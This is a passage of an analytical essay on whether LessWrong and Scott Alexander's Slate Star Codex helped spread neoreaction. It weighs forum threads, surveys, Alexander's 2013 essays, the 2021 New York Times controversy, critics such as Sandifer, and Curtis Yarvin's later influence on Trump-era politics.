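The debates on LessWrong itself are more awkward for the rationalists. In his reply to Finley, Yudkowsky said he couldn't remember seeing anyone else discuss Moldbug on the site in the past year or so. Nobody could have said so after 2014, when a user started a thread called *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* and it drew 621 comments. The user had discovered the movement "through LessWrong". Another commenter had never heard of it anywhere else, apart from Finley's article, which a friend had passed on as a joke. David Gerard, later Sandifer's editor, wrote that for a long time LessWrong was the only place to read such material outside the neoreactionaries' own blogs.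 (RationalWiki makes the same claim in nearly the same words, but Gerard also writes for RationalWiki, so this may be one witness rather than two.)

LessWrong introduced some people to neoreaction, but it is harder to tell whether it persuaded them. One commenter said that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber posts by actual neoreactionaries. The same person called the subject "catnip" for LessWrong because it was radical and unfamiliar, and because most other communities would have refused to discuss it. Another said that users often upvoted a neoreactionary's answer for its clarity without agreeing with it.

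A comment evidently by Alexander described how LessWrong's association with neoreaction reinforced itself. Someone associates the site with neoreactionaries, although there are "like ten of them here total". People then come there to discuss neoreaction, others see the discussion, and the association strengthens. He was probably right about this loop, but that year's survey found 29 neoreactionaries, so his estimate was too low unless he meant only regular posters.

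A commenter in the thread also made the best argument that the link went deeper than a shared audience, claiming that LessWrong's ideas prepared intelligent liberals for neoreaction. In this account, LessWrong taught its readers that the universe has no built-in tendency towards justice, and to analyse institutions as systems that optimise for something, perhaps the wrong thing. The commenter thought such readers could then easily come to see democracy as a huge malfunction. Other users pointed out that neoreactionaries borrowed a lot of LessWrong's jargon, which shows at least an influence on how they wrote.

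Nearly everyone on LessWrong had met these ideas, though, and about 98% of them did not become neoreactionaries. The universe's indifference to justice doesn't favour monarchy over democracy. A democrat can say that rulers also optimise for the wrong things and that elections are a way to stop them. Still, the 98% figure doesn't entirely refute the argument, because a site with thousands of readers could supply a large part of a movement of a few hundred people by converting one reader in a hundred.

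The personal stories in the thread are only weak evidence about the overlap, since they come from a handful of volunteers on an internet forum. One contributor became a conservative while growing up in Massachusetts, out of disgust at the excesses of local Democrats. Another had been interested for years in how groups treat things as sacred before reading Moldbug, and found the neoreactionary blogs friendly to that kind of discussion. Neither credited Yudkowsky or LessWrong for their views.

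Sandifer, relying on people who had been active on LessWrong, wrote that "a significant chunk" of the site had been vocally neoreactionary and that a larger chunk had been willing to take neoreactionary ideas seriously. The surveys suggest that the first claim is exaggerated, unless "a significant chunk" can mean a few vocal people, but the thread supports the second.

### How the story grew

Pein's article in The Baffler did not mention LessWrong. He had first learned of Moldbug from TechCrunch, and he treated neoreaction as an outgrowth of Silicon Valley libertarianism. He found the movement's small size less reassuring than Finley did, because he thought neoreactionaries were courting rich people in technology and did not need a mass following.

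Two years later, Armistead (2016) called LessWrong an "incubation centre" for neoreactionary ideas in *The Silicon Ideology*, a Marxist essay that classes neoreaction as a new kind of fascism. The essay placed LessWrong at the movement's "academic" pole, alongside the blogs of Yarvin, Land and Anissimov, and the message board 4chan at the opposite pole. None of its five listed references is about LessWrong. Its account of Yarvin and Thiel draws mostly on Pein but makes a stronger claim about Thiel. Finley had doubted that Thiel was a neoreactionary, and Pein had detected "a whiff" of Moldbug in Thiel's writing, but Armistead wrote that Thiel's 2009 essay had "sent the signal" that he was one.

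Armistead made one argument about ideas, that LessWrong hoped for a friendly superintelligent AI to rule humanity for its own good, and that neoreactionaries could easily accept such a ruler. RationalWiki says much the same about MIRI. The resemblance is real, since people could not vote out either Yudkowsky's AI or Yarvin's chief executive. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, while Yarvin's executive answers to shareholders. Yarvin also relied on people's freedom to leave to restrain his rulers, and nobody could leave if a single AI ruled the whole world.

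The boldest claim about the overlap came from the right. In 2016 Breitbart, a news site friendly to the alt-right, ran a guide to the alt-right by Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos, who wrote that neoreactionaries had appeared "quite by accident" out of debates on LessWrong. They meant this as praise. They said LessWrong had taught its members to think like machines, without worrying about other people's feelings, and that this naturally produced fearless heretics.

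This can't be right as a history of the movement's origin, because Yarvin published his manifesto in 2007 and LessWrong did not open until 2009. LessWrong users discussed the Breitbart article after Trump's election, by which time it had 32,760 shares on Facebook. One user made a more careful objection, writing that the two blogs surely shared more readers than two random blogs would, but that this was because Yudkowsky and Yarvin attracted the same sort of contrarian nerd, and LessWrong had not caused neoreaction. Another thought the story would survive because it suited everyone except the rationalists. Neoreactionaries could use it to look rational, and their opponents could use it to treat all the nerds they disliked as one group. When somebody suggested correcting the record for future historians, the first user agreed but was too busy to write anything longer.

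## Was Scott Alexander a route into neoreaction, and how has the charge changed since?

If any rationalist led large numbers of readers to neoreaction, it was most likely Scott Alexander. He is Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist who blogged under his first and middle names. His blog, Slate Star Codex, was very popular in the technology industry. In 2013 he wrote two long essays there about neoreaction, one making the best case he could for it and the other arguing against it. People have quarrelled about both essays ever since.

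### A summary and a rebuttal

Alexander published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell" in March 2013. It was an example of what rationalists call steelmanning, which means putting an opponent's position in its strongest form before answering it. He published his answer, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, that October. It runs to about 30,000 words, and in it he worried that he had done "too good a job" the first time. He had picked the arguments he found strong, including some he thought correct, and these were not always the ones neoreactionaries cared about. So in the FAQ he answered arguments made by two neoreactionaries, Yarvin and Michael Anissimov.

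One target was the claim that kings are secure. Neoreactionaries reason that an elected leader has to pander to voters and a dictator has to crush rivals, while a king whose position nobody questions needs to do neither and can focus on governing well. Yarvin's example was Elizabeth I of England. Only death could end her right to rule, so in his view she did not need to terrorise anyone.

Alexander replied that a ruler whose rivals can remove her only by killing her has more to fear from them than one who can lose an election and retire to the country. He cited the history of Elizabeth I and her family. Her grandfather won the throne in a civil war and survived several rebellions. Her half-sister Mary raised an army to take the crown from Lady Jane Grey, whom she later executed. When Thomas Wyatt raised an army to replace Mary with Elizabeth, Mary locked Elizabeth in the Tower of London.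 As queen, Elizabeth employed a secret police and made it treason to defend the Pope's authority over the English Church. Alexander added that only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes.

This evidence varies in strength. Rome never had a settled rule of succession, so a defender of hereditary monarchy could fairly exclude the emperors. Alexander also wrote that English-language news in Elizabeth's day had to come from Amsterdam, but the first known English newspapers printed there date from 1620, after her death. The Tudor rebellions are harder to dismiss, because Yarvin chose the example.

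Alexander also criticized the word "demotist". Yarvin used it for any regime that claims to rule in the name of the people, which puts Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States in one category. Anissimov could then say that demotist rulers kill far more people than kings do. Alexander showed the flaw in this reasoning with an invented word, "eargreyish", for grey animals with big ears. Elephants are eargreyish and enormous, so by the same reasoning eargreyish animals are bigger than other animals, and mice, which are also eargreyish, are bigger than grizzly bears.

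He also disputed neoreactionaries' account of how kings ruled. William the Conqueror killed about 100,000 people in northern England in 1069–70, perhaps 5% of the population. King Leopold of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State personally, and between two and fifteen million people died there. The argument about categories is stronger because it doesn't depend on how kings behaved. Even if every king had been gentle, Stalin's crimes would not be evidence against parliamentary government just because he claimed to rule for the people.

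In March 2014 Alexander added a note to the top of the FAQ saying he no longer endorsed everything in it, though he still thought many of the conclusions were right. He said the first part was weaker than it should have been, and he accepted the complaint that he had treated all neoreactionaries as if they agreed with Anissimov.

Sandifer misjudged which of Alexander's two essays was better. On Eruditorum Press in 2016, she called his summary one of the better sympathetic accounts of neoreaction and his rebuttal "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details". Her criticism is fair to the first part of the FAQ, in which Alexander checks Anissimov's claims about subjects such as suicide, debt and crime against the statistics. He shows, for example, that the Victorian murder rate was between 1 and 2 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in modern Britain. This refutes the claim that Victorian England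 had almost no crime, but a reader could accept every such correction and still favour monarchy. Her criticism is less fair to his argument about insecure monarchs, because if kings have to fight for their thrones like everybody else, the main reason for preferring them is gone.

### Does a fair hearing recruit people?

Critics of Alexander's method think that a charitable summary helps a movement spread its ideas. Yarvin's posts are long and hard to follow. A reader who would have given up on them could get the best of his case in one sitting from a writer they already trusted, and might never see the rebuttal that came seven months later.

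Alexander's defenders reply that people will come across these ideas anyway, and that those who have only heard them mocked will be badly prepared for a clever advocate. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew the rationalists well without being one, described rationalism in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) as a possible "off-ramp" from extremism. He meant that it can teach people who catch mainstream sources in an error to think carefully about each question instead of adopting a whole rival worldview. He also said that by giving right-wing views a charitable hearing, Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump.

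Both effects are probably real, so the dispute is about their sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read the two essays and 200 of them already leaned towards neoreaction. If the essays put off half of the 200 but convert one in a thousand of everyone else, the movement loses 100 people and gains about 100, so the essays have almost no net effect. Almost nobody who knew the readers would notice a conversion rate that low, so anecdotes from either side settle little. One reader, whose account could support either side, reported that the FAQ had put them off neoreaction for a while but that they later got into it and were impressed.

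To decide between the two views, researchers could give similar groups of people the summary alone, the summary with the rebuttal, or neither, and ask them about democracy some months later. Without such an experiment, dated records of what readers believed before and after they found the blog would help, but nobody appears to have collected either kind of evidence.

There is better evidence that the essays attracted people who were already neoreactionaries. In his ten-year retrospective, *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander wrote that the movement's supporters took his interest for sympathy and commented on his blog for years, while its enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him. He tentatively decided that writing the rebuttal had not been worth it. Some of the people who gathered on the blog wanted converts. A former participant in its discussions has quoted a far-right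 commenter who openly described arguments about race and IQ as a way to move liberals and libertarians towards white nationalism. These recruiters had a large audience, but how many people they won over is unknown.

### The New York Times article

The argument reached a much bigger audience in February 2021, when the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", by its technology reporter Cade Metz. Metz had started work on it the year before. According to Aaronson, who spent many hours helping him, Metz was interested partly because rationalists had been right early about Covid-19.

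Alexander asked the paper not to print his surname because he did not want his psychiatric patients reading his daily thoughts. When the paper said it would print it anyway, he deleted the blog and posted a protest that 513,000 people read. He then left his job, to keep his employer out of the affair, and started blogging again under his real name. The article came out soon afterwards.

Aaronson thought its central thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed only in the sense that if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things, and he thought the benefit was worth the risk. He complained that the paper insinuated bad motives through its word choice and omissions, but he did not accuse it of printing anything false.

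The best test of that complaint is a sentence about Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked race and IQ. The Times wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and then reported Murray's view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander quoted the passage from his post in *Statement on New York Times Article*. It doesn't discuss race, but whether a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky can learn to code. Alexander and Murray both doubted that he could, and both wanted to give poor people a guaranteed income instead.

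Alexander was right that the Times had misleadingly put two things together, but he slightly overstated his case in calling the position he shared with Murray "unrelated". The passage discusses how much of the difference between classes is hereditary, and Aaronson, defending Alexander, called the view "hereditarian leftism". That view is still fairly different from a belief about Black people.

Aaronson's defence also fails on chronology. The Times reported that Alexander had once listed Nick Land's blog among those he recommended, and Aaronson answered that this was before Land's neoreactionary turn. But Land published "The Dark Enlightenment" in 2012, a year before Slate Star Codex opened.

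Alexander responded to being linked to Peter Thiel by saying they had met once at a party and exchanged about two sentences. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Biden. He also believed the Times had written a hostile article to punish him for embarrassing it. He said people "in the know" had warned him to expect that, but he offered no other evidence.

*The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the controversy, points out that people were arguing about half a dozen separate questions as if they were one. Whether the Times should have printed Alexander's name has no bearing on whether it described his blog accurately. Many people were angry about the name and treated that as settling the other questions. At least one longtime reader who knew the blog well thought the article, fairly or not, left a broadly correct impression.

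The most striking new fact in the Times article concerned the investor Balaji Srinivasan, not Alexander. After TechCrunch published Finley's article in 2013, Srinivasan emailed Yarvin to say that they could not let that kind of story gain traction. According to Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021), which said the Times had buried the story, he proposed setting the "Dark Enlightenment" on vulnerable journalists. If so, a prominent investor was discussing with Yarvin how to use the movement's followers. This is much more direct evidence of a link between neoreaction and Silicon Valley than anything in Finley's article, but it involves no rationalists.

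A private email about neoreaction and human biodiversity, attributed to Alexander and dated 2014, also came out that month. In *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who defends him reads it as describing neoreactionary writing as endless garbage with a few nuggets of gold. Alexander's public retrospective similarly describes neoreaction as "a few interesting ideas and many terrible ideas", so the email adds little about his view of the movement. Readers still disagree about what the email shows about his views on race.

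### Sandifer's harsher verdict

Sandifer's main objection to Alexander in 2016 was that he had written a dull rebuttal. Six years later she told Robinson that he was "a gateway to outright fascist ideas" and, in his personal beliefs, a racist authoritarian. She said he had openly called himself a "race eugenicist", and a moment later that he "plays a little coy in public", claims that are hard to reconcile. As evidence about his readers, she said people on the blog's Reddit forum had posted a well-known white nationalist slogan.

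Sandifer has made the case more carefully elsewhere. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a critic's blog post, quotes her saying that Alexander looks like an innocent speculator who is only asking questions, and "Maybe he actually is." Her argument here hardly depends on his sincerity. She says that white supremacists exploit his community's tolerance for bad science about race, that he must know they do, and that anybody who writes about him without saying so is helping them recruit. In her essay "The Beigeness", she also blamed his prose. She thinks he strings together so many small bad arguments, at such length, that readers feel intelligent and never find the one that did the harm.

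*Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* quotes a passage that supports part of what she told Robinson. Alexander wrote that he liked "both basic income guarantees and eugenics". He thought that paying people an income on condition of sterilisation came too close to coercion, but was probably still better than the present system. Many readers will find that alarming, but the passage doesn't mention race or show that he is an authoritarian. The careful version of Sandifer's charge is the one worth answering, but it depends on recruitment figures that nobody has.

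### Did neoreaction go nowhere?

In his retrospective, Alexander argued, among other things, that the fuss over neoreaction had been unnecessary. He wrote that the movement "went nowhere" and gave five reasons. It wanted rule by a competent elite, and then Trump took over the American right by attacking elites. The alt-right was funnier and won over edgy young conservatives. Yarvin himself had moved on and now praised democracy because it could install a strong leader. More respectable movements, such as the campaign to build more housing, had taken up neoreaction's better ideas. Finally, dictatorship had become less appealing after Russia invaded Ukraine, though Alexander admitted that this last point might look premature by 2030.

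It looked premature well before then. In January 2025 Politico interviewed Yarvin as a writer whose once-fringe ideas were spreading through Trump's Washington. JD Vance, who became vice president that month, had cited Yarvin by name years earlier. Robinson and Sandifer discussed the connection in 2022, when Vance was running for the Senate. A magazine profile had alarmed Robinson because in it Vance said that the next president should fire everyone in the government, install loyalists and ignore any court that objected. Yarvin had been calling for the government to "retire all government employees" since 2012.

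But a politician can quote a writer to support something he already wanted to do. Republicans had been promising to cut back the civil service since Ronald Reagan's time, and in October 2020, late in his first term, Trump signed an order making it easier to fire officials. They didn't need Yarvin for the idea, but he may have supplied a theory in which officials belong to the Cathedral and purging them is a change of regime rather than a budget cut. Vance's references show that he knew the theory and liked some of it, but not that he would have acted differently without it.

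In May 2025, Alexander returned to the subject in *Moldbug Sold Out*, arguing that Yarvin had abandoned his own safeguards. In his old blog posts, Yarvin warned that a populist dictatorship would turn out like Hitler's. Besides the board of directors and the competing small states, he required a ruler who came to power without being elected or seeking it. He also agreed that rulers with enemies become violent, which is close to Alexander's point about the Tudors. Yarvin proposed fitting every weapon with a cryptographic lock, so that the ruler could disable any rebel's guns and the board could disable the ruler's.

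Alexander listed sixteen tests that Yarvin had set for a genuine reactionary regime and judged that the Trump administration met none of them. He also answered the argument Yarvin now prefers, that Apple is run like a monarchy and works better than any government department. He replied that the state would stop a chief executive from pocketing the shareholders' money, but a head of state has nobody above him to stop him, which is the problem the separation of powers is meant to solve.

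The score measures whether Trump has followed Yarvin's blueprint, but a writer can have plenty of influence on people who ignore his blueprint. Alexander himself assumes this when he says that Yarvin dropped his principles when his ideas "started getting close to power", and that Yarvin lends Trump's ordinary autocratic habits the glamour of a cleverer system. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement went nowhere. The retrospective was right that the bloggers and their company-states were finished, but its forecast about Yarvin was wrong.

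In *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, written just after the Times article, the economist Noah Smith pointed out that technology companies had backed Black Lives Matter and banned Trump from their platforms. He wrote that if Alexander's blog had been spreading right-wing ideas among the industry's leaders, the effect had "yet to show up in the data". In January 2025 several of those leaders sat behind Trump at his inauguration. This weakens Smith's argument, but it doesn't vindicate the theory he was attacking. New regulations, lawsuits and Trump's return to office are much likelier explanations for the change than a blog the leaders might have read in 2014.

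### Other family trees

Some historians give the rationalists only a small role in explaining the same ideas. In *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), Quinn Slobodian argues that an important part of today's far right grew out of neoliberalism, the free-market movement associated with Friedrich Hayek, rather than in revolt against it. After the Cold War, some free-marketeers decided that socialism had survived as feminism, civil rights law and environmentalism. To put inequality beyond argument, they appealed to nature, especially to claims about race and inherited intelligence. Slobodian's examples include Murray and Hans-Hermann Hoppe.

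This account fits Yarvin well, since he counts Hoppe among his influences. It also suggests where LessWrong's interest in human biodiversity came from, since *The Bell Curve* was fifteen years old when the site opened. It makes the rationalists one audience among several for ideas that other people had developed. They could still have helped spread those ideas, because an argument about IQ reaches different readers on a psychiatrist's blog than in a libertarian newsletter. Sandifer could accept all of this, since her book includes an essay on the Austrian School.

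In September 2026, an essay by Ian Duncan extended the charge to AI safety researchers. Their field does have a historical connection to the rationalists. Aaronson noted that established experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in starting it. But Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction, so his role doesn't show that the field's politics are neoreactionary. Old LessWrong threads and Alexander's comment section don't show that either, because they record what other people thought a decade ago. A critic would need to show that the researchers themselves want to give power to rulers whom nobody can remove.
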